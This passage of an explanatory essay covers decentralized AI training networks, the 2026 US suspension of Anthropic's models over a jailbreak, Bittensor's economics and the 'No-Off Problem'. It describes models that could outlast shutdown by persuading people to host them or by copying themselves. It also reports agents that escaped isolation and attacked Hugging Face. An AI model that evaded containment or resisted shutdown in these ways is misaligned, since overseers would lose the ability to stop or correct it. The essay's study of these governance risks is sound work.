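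The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix a serious jailbreak and that the government acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic denied the refusal (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter also said that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

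Anthropic also disputes that the jailbreak was serious. Amazon's researchers had used it to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter contained no technical details that would contradict it.

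On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

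Politicians abroad made arguments close to the one Long had made two years earlier. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Many of these politicians wanted their countries to have their own AI, which is a different remedy from a network that no country controls.

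Investors in Bittensor were making the case for decentralized AI well before the suspension. Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, written before the December 2025 cut in new TAO, argued that the growth of the AI industry increases the need for decentralized alternatives. Grayscale sells cryptocurrency investments and announced a step toward offering a Bittensor trust in the same report, so it stands to gain if the argument persuades people to buy TAO. Its founder, Barry Silbert, told a conference that the next big wave in crypto would be its convergence with AI (Fortune, 2025). He also stands to gain, because he runs Digital Currency Group, which Fortune (2024) named among the large buyers of TAO.

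### Dangerous, effective, or both

The suspension shows that customers who have done nothing wrong can lose access overnight to a model run by one company, and that few rules governed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment. S&P Global (2026) reported his view that the order needed no review by other departments. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, found some public basis for the government's concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreigner.

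The legal basis was uncertain as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. Export law also normally covers handing over technology, such as source code, but Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions and never the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible, but called the order "standardless" and noted that the two sides disagreed about the facts.

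Still, Anthropic was able to take a model used around the world offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. If the jailbreak had given criminals a powerful new weapon, that speed might have mattered a great deal. The shutdown was also reversible, so if it was a mistake, users lost about 19 days of access.

Many people who objected to the order still want governments to have this power. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is fair and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called the shutdown reckless, and its author has backed every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable. Congressman Ted Lieu signed a letter questioning the order in June. In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, his office posted *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) on his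 website. These critics would respond to misuse of the power with better rules about who may use it and when.

Supporters of decentralization can fairly reply that rules only help if governments follow them. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. A network that no one could switch off would protect its users whoever was in office. That argument is persuasive for Wilson's reading tutor, which could do little harm, but much less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

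### Who answers to whom

Even if no outsider can stop a network, somebody has to decide how its model behaves. In Long's plan the owners decide, and he accepts that those who contribute more computing power will have more influence. On a Bittensor subnet, whoever holds most of the stake can determine what every miner earns. Students and hospital patients have no vote on such a network unless they buy one or earn one by contributing hardware. Someone the model harms may be unable to find out who owns it.

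Owners also lose money if customers leave, which gives them a reason to keep the model useful and reliable. But Long expects them to be reluctant to give up a profitable model even if others think it is dangerous. That reluctance would add to what he calls the No-Off Problem, which is that no single party can halt a collectively trained and hosted model.

A company answers to its shareholders, to customers who can leave or sue, and to the law of the country where it operates. The US government also had to answer for the June order, though slowly. Within six days, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer sued on June 23, and members of both parties questioned Kessler in July. Access to the models was restored through negotiations between the company and the government, not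 through any of these challenges. Still, the officials had to defend their decision in public, and American voters can eventually replace the people who appointed them.

Long's case is most convincing for users outside the United States, such as British hospitals, because they have no say in American elections. Under his plan, a hospital or its government could earn credentials for using a model by helping to train it, and would no longer need an American company's permission. But a country that supplied 1 percent of the computing power would own roughly 1 percent of the model, so larger owners could easily outvote it. Long doesn't explain whether a majority could cancel a minority's credentials. If it could, the hospital would still depend on other owners for access, with no court or parliament to appeal to.

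## The case that an off switch is being removed

Long, who named the No-Off Problem, is building a network that could have it. He calls it the core risk of Protocol Learning, but still expects Protocol Learning to make advanced AI safer overall. Researchers who study how governments could control AI have since taken up the problem.

### How a model could outlast attempts to stop it

Long starts with a model in a company's data center, where a few people can cut the power or disconnect the servers. A model hosted by a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all of it. He then supposes that the model has become persuasive enough to get people to add hardware to the network. Its trainers might have designed it to persuade, or their attempts to make it safe might have failed, and it would not need to be conscious in either case. New machines could then replace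 the ones that left, so participants could stop the model only by all pulling out within a short time.

Money makes participants less likely to abandon a model. They earn more when the model is more useful, so they would lose the most by leaving a very capable one. For the model to stop running, newcomers would also have to turn down that income. *A Third Path* (Long, 2025) explains that Pluralis wants to prevent any participant from obtaining the full weights, so that nobody can serve the model more cheaply elsewhere. Income from the model then goes to the people who trained it, which also gives them a reason to keep the network running.

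Stopping such a model would not really take everyone. It would be enough to lose every copy of one piece. As an illustration, suppose a network splits a model into 100 pieces and ten hosts hold a copy of each. If every host leaves with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that the network still has the whole model is

$$(1-q^{10})^{100}$$

If half the hosts leave, the model has a 91 percent chance of surviving. The chance falls to 55 percent if 60 percent leave, and to 6 percent if 70 percent leave. But these departures can destroy the model only if they happen faster than the remaining hosts can copy its pieces to newcomers. And if every participant has a full copy, as in training runs that use Gauntlet, one participant with enough hardware could keep the model going.

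### Why each host might stay

Even hosts who agree that a model is harmful may each be better off continuing to host it. In a hypothetical network, there are 1,000 hosts, and the model needs 300 of them to run. Each month, the network divides $600,000 equally among the hosts online, and each host spends $200 on electricity. The model's damage costs each of the 1,000 hosts $2,500 a month, whether or not they keep hosting it.

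| Other hosts who stay | Result for a host who stays | Result for a host who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | −$2,100 | −$2,500 |
| 399 | −$1,200 | −$2,500 |
| 299 | −$700 | $0 |

If everyone left, the damage would stop and each host would be $2,100 better off than if everyone stayed. But a host who leaves alone gives up $400 a month and suffers the damage anyway. Staying becomes more profitable as others leave, because fewer hosts share the payment. A host gains by leaving only when so many others have left that the network can't run without that host.

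The example assumes the total payment stays the same. Bittensor does create a fixed amount of TAO per block, however many miners there are, but the price of TAO can fall. If customers left or traders panicked, hosts might no longer earn enough to cover their electricity bills, and they would leave without needing to agree to. The incentive to stay is therefore strongest while customers still want the model despite the harm.

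In another way the example is too optimistic, because it assumes the damage falls on the hosts. If it falls on other people instead, the hosts may not want to stop at all. They would then be more like the owners of a factory that pollutes a river used only by people downstream.

### What governments would lose

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines the same problem from a government's perspective. It distinguishes decentralized training, in which many people contribute computers and nobody coordinates them, from a single company's training across several data centers. The company may use similar methods, but a government can still order it to stop.

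One concern Kryś and colleagues raise is that decentralized networks could spread dangerous capabilities by letting many more people develop and own powerful models, even if the companies that now release open-weight models stop. They add that the later stages of training, which can bring out stronger capabilities, are well suited to slow connections. They don't conclude that this spread is harmful on balance. They want governments to ask how much the networks add to existing risk, and they think intervention may be unnecessary if the networks stay far behind the leading companies and defenses improve.

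They also fear that governments would no longer be able to shut models down, because a true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious place to intervene or party to hold accountable. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent his letter in June 2026, he could address it to Anthropic. If thousands of strangers each host a small part of a model, it is unclear who should receive such a letter.

Responsibility could become even harder to trace if an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own, controlled the money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, describes agents that keep their cryptographic keys in secure hardware that even the person who set up the agent can't access. The model's provider, the hardware maker, the computing network and the token holders would all contribute to running the agent, but none of them could stop it. A simpler version already exists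 on a system called Spore.fun, where agents have held their own cryptocurrency wallets and launched tokens to pay their running costs since 2024. Some of these agents died out under market pressure, so an agent that nobody can switch off may still run out of money.

### Is this worse than releasing the weights?

Kryś and colleagues argue that a peer-to-peer network could make open-weight models harder to control, even though nobody can recall such a model already. Running one for large numbers of users takes specialized chips, which are mostly in big data centers and cost more than most people can afford. A government can therefore act against the data centers even after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. It would lose that option if a network could combine enough scattered machines to do the same job.

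How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon might need just one copy on a small private cluster, which controls on large data centers would not prevent. For this kind of misuse, an open-weight release is already about as bad as a peer-to-peer network. Kryś and colleagues' argument is stronger for harms that require volume, such as fraud against millions of people or operations that use thousands of agents at once.

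*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues) describes a way to make the pieces of a model that participants hold incompatible, so that nobody can collect them and assemble the full model. If this works, Pluralis's design would make a model harder to shut down than one on a company's servers, but possibly easier to get rid of than one that anyone can download, because it could not outlast its network.

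### Keeping the option to halt

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop AI development worldwide, not just shut down one model. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect that AI far more capable than people would probably escape human control and cause human extinction. MIRI favors an eventual worldwide halt until researchers know how to build such systems safely. Because too few governments agree, Barnett and Scher ask for an "Off Switch", which is more modest because building it would not commit anyone to using it. It would consist of the technical equipment, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI around the world, perhaps for decades.

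Most plans of this kind depend on controlling chips, which are easier to find and count than algorithms or data. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to the computing needed for dangerous training runs. Barnett's version would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and ban training above a set amount of computing. Training across many clusters could undermine this, since each might be too small to need monitoring. MIRI's researchers think they could probably find a large secret network of this kind (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026).

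Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He doesn't know where the point of no return is and thinks governments may recognize it only after passing it, so he wants them to act early. That is a good reason to track chips, which costs relatively little, but a weaker reason to restrict research on distributed training. The large AI companies use and publish similar methods, so the technique would remain available even if the token networks were stopped.

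Barnett and Scher acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse an Off Switch. They would reduce that risk through a treaty that sets the same rules for every country and that countries enforce jointly. Supporters of decentralized AI may doubt that powerful countries would keep to such a treaty, and Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of lasting bad government under their plan as medium.

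There is also some doubt about how much of an off switch exists today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites Mueller, a skeptic who calls AI computing "just distributed computing" and considers it unrealistic to govern, because doing so would require control over practically all networked computers. This view goes too far for the largest models, whose training still relies on concentrated supplies of advanced chips, but it could become more accurate if training on ordinary scattered machines keeps improving.

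Legal authority to stop AI is weak even when companies run it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements about stopping AI in only seven. Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm caused by AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have intervened in fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring, they mostly lacked clear legal authority, while for vehicles, robots and other autonomous systems they mostly lacked the technical means. A peer-to-peer network could extend that technical gap to ordinary chatbots and image generators. A government might then pass the law it lacks today but no longer have a practical way to enforce it.

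### How capable the model would have to be

The No-Off Problem is usually about an AI that escapes human control, but most of Long's steps would apply to a much less capable one. A model that writes scam messages or makes sexual images of real people could stay online as long as enough hosts kept it running. The hosts would earn money from paying customers, and the victims might have nobody to complain to.

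Such a service could get hardware by paying people to provide it. Long himself estimates that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. That is roughly 70 times what 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would draw at full power. Bitcoin attracted the mining equipment with a fixed rule for paying miners. Most of that equipment is useless for AI, but the same method could attract machines that can run it.

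The worst outcomes depend more on a capable model. A scam service does continuing damage, but it won't plan its own survival. A model that could find money, rent machines and copy itself onto them might replace departing hosts without persuading anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey, calls such systems "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents". It reports that existing models could copy themselves on the same machine but could not complete the whole move to outside computers, with identity checks a particular obstacle.

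That is only partly reassuring. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Breaking into a company is different from setting up a lasting copy of oneself, and Hugging Face stopped them. Still, Perez takes the incident as evidence that AI systems can evade containment outside the laboratory. A network that accepts anyone with tokens may lack the identity checks that held earlier models back.

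### How decentralized the network would have to be

The full argument describes a network that does not exist yet. When Long wrote in 2024, no training system had all five properties he considered necessary: working over ordinary internet connections, splitting up models too large for one machine, letting participants come and go, withstanding sabotage without a central server, and using computers of very different power. A year later, Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training system either. Most systems used a central server to combine results or an organization to assign and monitor the work.

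Bittensor still has central parts too, including its approved block producer and the program that assigns layers in IOTA. So the safety case is mainly an objection to these projects' goals. There is reason to raise it now, because if Bittensor's founders give up control slowly, as planned, there may be no single day on which the network becomes impossible to stop. Objections would also be most useful while somebody can still act on them.

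### Why Long still expects less risk overall

Long sets the No-Off Problem against several dangers that he thinks Protocol Learning would reduce, including concentrated power, hidden training methods and the race between companies. He concludes that the overall risk would fall. He doesn't estimate how likely or severe any of these dangers are, so the conclusion rests on his judgment that the improvements together outweigh the new risk.

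Critics can answer that one irreversible disaster could outweigh many smaller improvements. They can also use Long's own assumption against him, that networks will gather far more computing power than any company has. That much computing power might end the race between companies, as he hopes, but it would also let the networks train models more powerful than any company's, the models people would most need to be able to stop. If the networks stay small, the No-Off Problem is less serious, but the companies have little reason to stop racing.

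Better checks on submitted work could make a dangerous training run harder to stop. Long suggests that outsiders could derail such a run by deliberately submitting bad work, but only if the network's checks are imperfect. The reliable checks he wants for honest training would remove that option, and he thinks physically disrupting communications might then be the only one left.

Much of what Long hopes for doesn't depend on removing the switch. Several countries could pay for a model together, publish its training recipe, share ownership and still agree on a way to shut it down in an emergency. Long could reply that whoever controlled the shutdown would have the power he wants to spread out. His critics would accept some misuse of that power because a government can restore a model it was wrong to turn off, as the United States did with Fable 5. If a dangerous model couldn't be stopped, nobody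 could correct the mistake that way.

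## The case that these networks change little

Skeptics doubt that networks of strangers will train important models, though Long and his critics both expect it. Anyone can already download better models than these networks have produced, and Bittensor's miners depend much more on buyers of its tokens than on users of its AI.

### Better models are already free

Covenant-72B, which Bittensor miners trained with Gauntlet, is probably the most capable model that a permissionless network has pretrained. It has 72 billion weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, about 39 times as many. More weights don't guarantee a better model, and very large models often use only a fraction of their weights for each word.

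The models that Bittensor's subnets sell are also evidence of what customers want. According to *Bittensor, explained the way you’d explain it to a friend* (2026), an anonymous promotional site, miners on the Engy subnet were running Kimi K3 in August 2026 for half its maker's price. Khan's *Last Week in Chutes* (2026) reported that another subnet, Chutes, promoted DeepSeek V4 Flash and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B that month. Templar, the subnet that trained Covenant-72B, had no outside revenue in March, according to Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026).

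Nobody can recall Kimi K3 either, so anyone who wants a model that no government can take away, including a criminal, can use it instead of waiting for a network to train a weaker one.

This argument depends on companies continuing to release their weights. Long predicted in 2024 that they would stop. He thought free releases helped companies that were behind attract developers, but that nobody could keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Almost two years later, Chutes was still adding new open-weight models to its catalog. If the releases stopped, existing models would remain available but slowly fall behind, and the networks might become one of the few sources of new open-weight models.

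### Slower and more expensive training

Long puts an ordinary internet connection at 100 megabytes per second and the links inside a large AI cluster at 200 gigabytes per second, which is 2,000 times as fast. Careful methods avoid most of the resulting delay. In one experiment he cites, slower connections reduced the training speed of a model with a billion weights by roughly 20 percent.

A training run that needs $10 million of computing in a data center would need $12.5 million on a network whose machines cost the same per hour but do a fifth less work. Paying miners through a Bittensor subnet adds much more, because by default they get only 41 percent of the subnet's new alpha tokens. The subnet would have to create about $30 million worth of alpha for miners to receive $12.5 million.

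The machines may be cheaper than this assumes, because someone with a gaming computer has already paid for it and may ask for little more than the cost of electricity. Long also expects competition to favor participants with cheap power. But a company can build its data center where power is cheap too, and it doesn't have to pay validators to check whether its own staff are cheating.

A developer without money may still prefer the network, since token buyers cover the $30 million. Covenant, the AI lab behind Templar, trained its model this way. In April 2026 it left Bittensor and sold all its subnet tokens, complaining that Steeves had too much control. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that Steeves accused Covenant's founder of trying to raise capital on the strength of the training run. Nous Research, which had closed its Bittensor subnet earlier, raised money at a $1 billion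 valuation. These two departures fit the skeptics' view that a developer who can get funding elsewhere has little reason to stay, though they are too few to prove it.

### Customers' money and new tokens

Bittensor's blockchain records every token it creates, but customers pay for AI services off the chain, so nobody has a complete account of the network's sales. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) puts customers' payments to all subnets at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026. Pine Analytics could verify only $3 million to $15 million a year.

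The higher figure is hard to believe. BlockEden.xyz names Chutes as the standout subnet, yet DefiLlama, which tracks crypto projects' finances, shows Chutes taking in $1.39 million that quarter. Pine Analytics says the subnet with the highest sales is Targon, which sells private computing to businesses, and cites an unaudited projection of $10.4 million a year. At that rate, the two together would account for about $4 million of the quarter's $43 million.

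Other large "revenue" figures don't measure AI sales. The $17 million a year that Gaspar cites from the data firm Artemis consists of subnet registration fees and transaction fees. The "protocol revenue" in Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) is the share of the subnets' new tokens that goes to people who keep TAO in root.

At Bittensor's July 2026 price of $188.70, the 3,600 TAO created each day are worth about $248 million a year. Sales of $3 million to $15 million would cover 1 to 6 percent of that. Own Your Mind's *Whose hard cap is actually in the code* (2026) separately estimates sales at no more than 6.4 percent of the value of new TAO. The estimate combines the priced traffic of one subnet on a public service that passes queries to AI providers with everything the subnets had reported themselves. The paper's pseudonymous author holds several other AI tokens.

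Chutes has the best sales record to examine. It took in $388,111, or about $12,500 a day, in August 2026, the last month for which DefiLlama's data look complete. The subnet creates 7,200 alpha tokens a day for its participants. The table values these tokens at the November 26 price of $10.83 each and uses the default split.

| Chutes, per day | Alpha | Value |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens for miners | 2,952 | $32,000 |
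| New tokens for validators and stakers | 2,952 | $32,000 |
| New tokens for the subnet's owner | 1,296 | $14,000 |
| All new tokens for participants | 7,200 | $78,000 |
| Customers' payments | | $12,500 |

At November's token price, customers' payments equal 16 percent of what participants receive, or 39 percent of the miners' share. The subnet creates about $6.20 in new tokens for every dollar of sales. At the August price of $14.63 listed in DefiLlama's *TAO*, sales would have covered only 12 percent of what participants receive. But participants couldn't all sell at the listed price, because heavy selling would push it down.

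Customers pay miners indirectly. According to Gaspar, Chutes uses all or most of its revenue to buy back its own alpha. This supports the price of the tokens that miners earn. The rest of the demand has to come from other buyers, including investors and the chain itself, which buys alpha with new TAO.

Targon may be closer to supporting itself through sales. At the August snapshot's price of $11.24, the alpha it issues in a year would be worth about $29.5 million. If the projected $10.4 million in sales is right, customers would cover about 35 percent of that amount, and most of the miners' share.

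### A dispute over the subsidy

In March, Pine Analytics valued the TAO going to the Chutes subnet at $52 million a year and estimated the subnet's sales at $1.3 million to $2.4 million. By those figures, Chutes received $22 to $40 in subsidy for each dollar of sales.

Seth Bloomberg of Unsupervised Capital, which Fortune describes as a hedge fund dedicated to Bittensor, disputed this. TAO Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal* summarizes his reply that miners earn alpha, not TAO, and that Chutes still paid its miners even though it was receiving no new TAO when he wrote. He also put Chutes's sales at $1.3 million in 90 days, or about $5.2 million a year.

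DefiLlama's figures support Bloomberg on sales. He is also right about alpha, but that doesn't remove the subsidy. To pay an electricity bill, a miner must find a buyer for the alpha, and customers' payments cover only a small part of it.

Pine Analytics also calculated what Chutes would have to charge without the TAO it receives. It divided the value of all that TAO by the amount of text Chutes processed and got $1.41 per million word pieces, the unit AI providers usually charge by. Together AI charged $0.88 for a Llama model, and DeepSeek V3 cost $0.40 to $0.80. The $1.41 figure seems too pessimistic because it includes the shares of validators, stakers and the subnet's owner. The miners' 41 percent comes to about $0.58, which is close to the rivals' prices.

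Even so, Chutes' customers were paying much less than that. Agar (2026) reports in *From Volume to Value* that Chutes processed about 7.1 million word pieces per dollar of revenue in March, or about 14 cents per million. Without a subsidy, Chutes might be able to match its rivals, but it would probably lose the low prices that attract many of its users.

### Paying for a model that anyone can copy

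A network that releases its weights has another problem, because it has to earn back the cost of training them. If $C$ is the training cost, $Q$ the amount of text the network processes for customers, $p$ the price and $s$ the network's cost of serving it, the network recovers its money only if

$$(p-s)\,Q \ge C$$

Once the weights are public, a company can download them and serve the model from a data center. The company has no training cost to recover, and its serving costs are probably lower than those of the network's scattered machines. Competition then pushes the price down toward the company's costs, and the network may lose money on every query.

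For example, suppose training costs $20 million and the network can serve the model for 50 cents per million word pieces. To break even on sales of 40 trillion word pieces, it must charge $1.00 per million. A company that can serve the same weights for 40 cents could charge half the network's price and still make a profit.

This is why Long wants unextractable models. If outsiders could host the finished model more cheaply, he argues, nobody would have a reason to join the training. Under his plan, participants could sell the credentials they earn to anyone who wants to use the model. The plan requires that extracting a usable copy take any group of participants more computing than training the model from scratch.

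Keeping the weights secret would stop a rival from selling the same model, but customers could still choose a different one. In the example, they won't pay $1.00 if they can get an equally good open-weight model for 40 cents. Pluralis therefore has to train models that are better than open-weight models, at least for some customers, and do it over slower connections than its competitors use. That will be difficult as long as companies keep releasing strong open-weight models.

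People who bought Templar's tokens paid for Covenant-72B, but its license lets anyone use it for free, and the paper describing its training is public. In March, Templar was still working on a training service that it could sell to businesses, according to Pine Analytics.

### Could the economics change?

Supporters compare Bittensor's subsidies to the new coins that built Bitcoin's mining industry. By late 2025, Bitcoin miners were making more than a billion trillion guesses per second, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. But Bitcoin still hasn't shown that it can manage without a subsidy. The school notes that new coins are a shrinking source of income for miners and that transaction fees may not be enough to replace them.

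Chutes also has competitors that sell the same service for less, while Bitcoin's miners don't compete with a company selling the same ledger for less. Pine Analytics compares Chutes with Uber and DoorDash, which used their subsidized years to build networks of drivers and customers that rivals couldn't easily copy. A customer can switch to Chutes by changing only the web address its software sends queries to, as Khan explains, and can leave just as easily.

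Bittensor has some time to find more paying customers before its subsidies are cut. At the current rate, the next cut in new TAO will come around the start of 2030, not in late 2026 or 2027 as Pine Analytics expected. New alpha is cut on a separate schedule for each subnet, though, and Gaspar expects the first of these cuts as early as 2027. So far, Chutes isn't replacing its subsidy with sales, which were 20 percent lower in August 2026 than in January.

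Falling costs could help. In the six weeks to March 20, Chutes raised its revenue per graphics processor by 44.9 percent, mostly by dropping customers who cost too much. Agar cites a privately hosted model that cost nine times what it earned. Some companies were using $20-a-month accounts to run as much as $6,400 worth of queries. Chutes can stop losses like these only once, and its total revenue fell by about a quarter over the same period.

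Training may get cheaper too. Jon Durbin of Chutes estimates that small desktop machines could do about ten times as much training per unit of electricity as a conventional setup, though Khan cautions that nobody has measured this on the actual hardware. Cheaper chips and better methods would also help the data centers, so the networks would become more competitive only if their costs fell faster.

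Regulation could make a bigger difference. If governments limited training in data centers, as Barnett proposes, a $30 million run might be the only option for a developer who couldn't get permission for a $10 million one. The skeptics' argument about cost is therefore weakest under the strict controls that many safety researchers want.

The same is true of access to finished models. Khan describes a plan to turn Chutes into a federation of providers in countries such as the United States, Britain and Singapore, each following local law. If one country restricted a model, the provider there would stop serving it and pass its share of the computing to a provider elsewhere. This might keep an open-weight model available to British hospitals after an American ban, but it couldn't have kept Fable 5 online in June, because only Anthropic had the weights.

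## How a large model is trained over ordinary internet connections

The cost estimates in the last section are based on the assumption that slow connections waste about a fifth of a network's computing power. With standard training methods, slow connections would waste nearly all of it. Participants can avoid this by each training a full copy of the model and exchanging results only occasionally, or by each holding just a few of the model's layers.

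### Why training normally happens in one building

A large training run feeds text to thousands of chips at once. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the same model and calculates a gradient from different text. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so they start the next step with identical models.

A gradient has one number for every weight. For Covenant-72B, that is 72.7 billion numbers, or about 291 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The links inside a large AI cluster, which Long puts at 200 gigabytes per second, could send them in about a second and a half. An internet connection that uploads 110 megabits per second would take almost six hours. Covenant's participants computed a step in about 40 seconds, so sending the full gradient at every step over such a connection would have left their chips idle more than 99 percent of the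 time.

Unreliable machines are the other obstacle. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training step can't finish until every participant has finished it, so one broken chip holds up all the others. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company can keep spare machines ready and restart from a recently saved copy, but on a network where strangers leave every few minutes, the run would spend most of its time restarting.

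### DiLoCo: train alone, then average

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, dates from 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the method and measure how well it works on models of different sizes. Every participant starts a round with the same weights, $\theta_{\text{start}}$, and trains alone for $H$ steps (30 in most of their experiments). If participant $m$ ends the round with the weights $\theta_m$, its pseudo-gradient is

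$$\Delta_m = \theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_m$$

The $M$ participants average their pseudo-gradients and use the result to update the shared model:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta_{\text{start}}, \Delta)$$

OuterOpt is the rule for updating the model's weights from the participants' pseudo-gradients. The simplest rule subtracts the average pseudo-gradient from each weight. If a weight starts at 1.00 and three participants end the round with 0.90, 0.80 and 1.00, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.20 and 0. The average is 0.10, so the new weight is 0.90. DiLoCo normally adds momentum, so the model also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds, which works much better than plain averaging.

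With 30 steps per round, participants communicate a thirtieth as often, but they still have to wait for the slowest one at the end of each round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google researchers that removes this wait. It connects several groups of chips, called learners, to a central program. After a short grace period for slower learners, the program combines whichever updates have arrived and sends the result back to all of them. A learner that breaks down misses some updates and catches up later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight learners did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training, even when ordinary training could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

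The Google researchers also trained a 12-billion-weight model with eight learners spread over four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the learners in one data center, while ordinary training over the same long-distance links was more than ten times slower. However, these learners were data-center clusters with much better connections than a household's. For a 5-billion-weight model that computes one step per second in eight places, Douillard and colleagues estimate that keeping the chips busy 90 percent of the time takes 183 gigabits per second of bandwidth with ordinary training and 3 with their method. Rounding the pseudo-gradients to 4 bits per number lowers that to 0.75 gigabits per second, which is still more than many homes can upload.

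### SparseLoCo: send only the largest changes

With DiLoCo alone, each participant in Covenant-72B's training would have spent almost six hours uploading after every 20 minutes of computing, because a full pseudo-gradient is as large as a gradient. Lidin and colleagues therefore used SparseLoCo, which sends only a small part of the pseudo-gradient.

At the end of a round, participant $r$ takes its new pseudo-gradient $\Delta_r$ and adds $e_r$, a record of what it left out of earlier updates. It keeps only the largest entries (Top-$k$) and rounds them to a few bits ($Q$):

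$$\widehat{\Delta}_r = Q\bigl(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_r + \Delta_r)\bigr)$$

Everything it has not sent goes back into the record for the next round:

$$e_r^{\text{new}} = \beta e_r + \Delta_r - \widehat{\Delta}_r$$

The participants then download one another's updates, average them, and all make the same change to the model:

$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\widehat{\Delta}_r$$

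Here $R$ is the number of contributors. Covenant-72B used $\beta = 0.95$ and, for most of the run, $\alpha = 1$.

The record $e_r$ is called error feedback. It lets small changes in the same direction add up over several rounds until they are large enough to send. Suppose a change must reach 10 units to be among the largest, and training moves a certain weight by 3 units every round. The participant has 3 units waiting after one round, 0.95 × 3 + 3 ≈ 5.9 after two, 8.6 after three and 11.1 after four, so it sends the change in the fourth round. But because the record fades by 5 percent per round, it can never hold more than 20 times the change made in one round. If the weight moved by only 0.4 units each round, the total would stay below 8 and the participant would never send the change. SparseLoCo therefore loses some information, although Lidin and colleagues describe error feedback as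 a way to avoid this.

To choose the largest entries, SparseLoCo divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends 64 from each. Every value that it sends needs 12 bits for its position in the block, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and 2 bits for its size. Compared with sending the whole block at 32 bits per value, the saving is

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (12 + 2)} = \frac{131{,}072}{896} \approx 146$$

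An update for 72.7 billion weights shrinks from about 291 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes. Participants also send it only once every 30 steps, so they upload roughly 4,400 times less data than if they sent a full gradient at every step.

Two bits can represent only four values. When Douillard and colleagues rounded every entry of their pseudo-gradients to 4 bits, the loss rose by only 0.09 percent, but at 2 bits it rose by 32 percent and the model was useless. SparseLoCo probably works with 2 bits because its error feedback also carries the rounding errors forward to later rounds.

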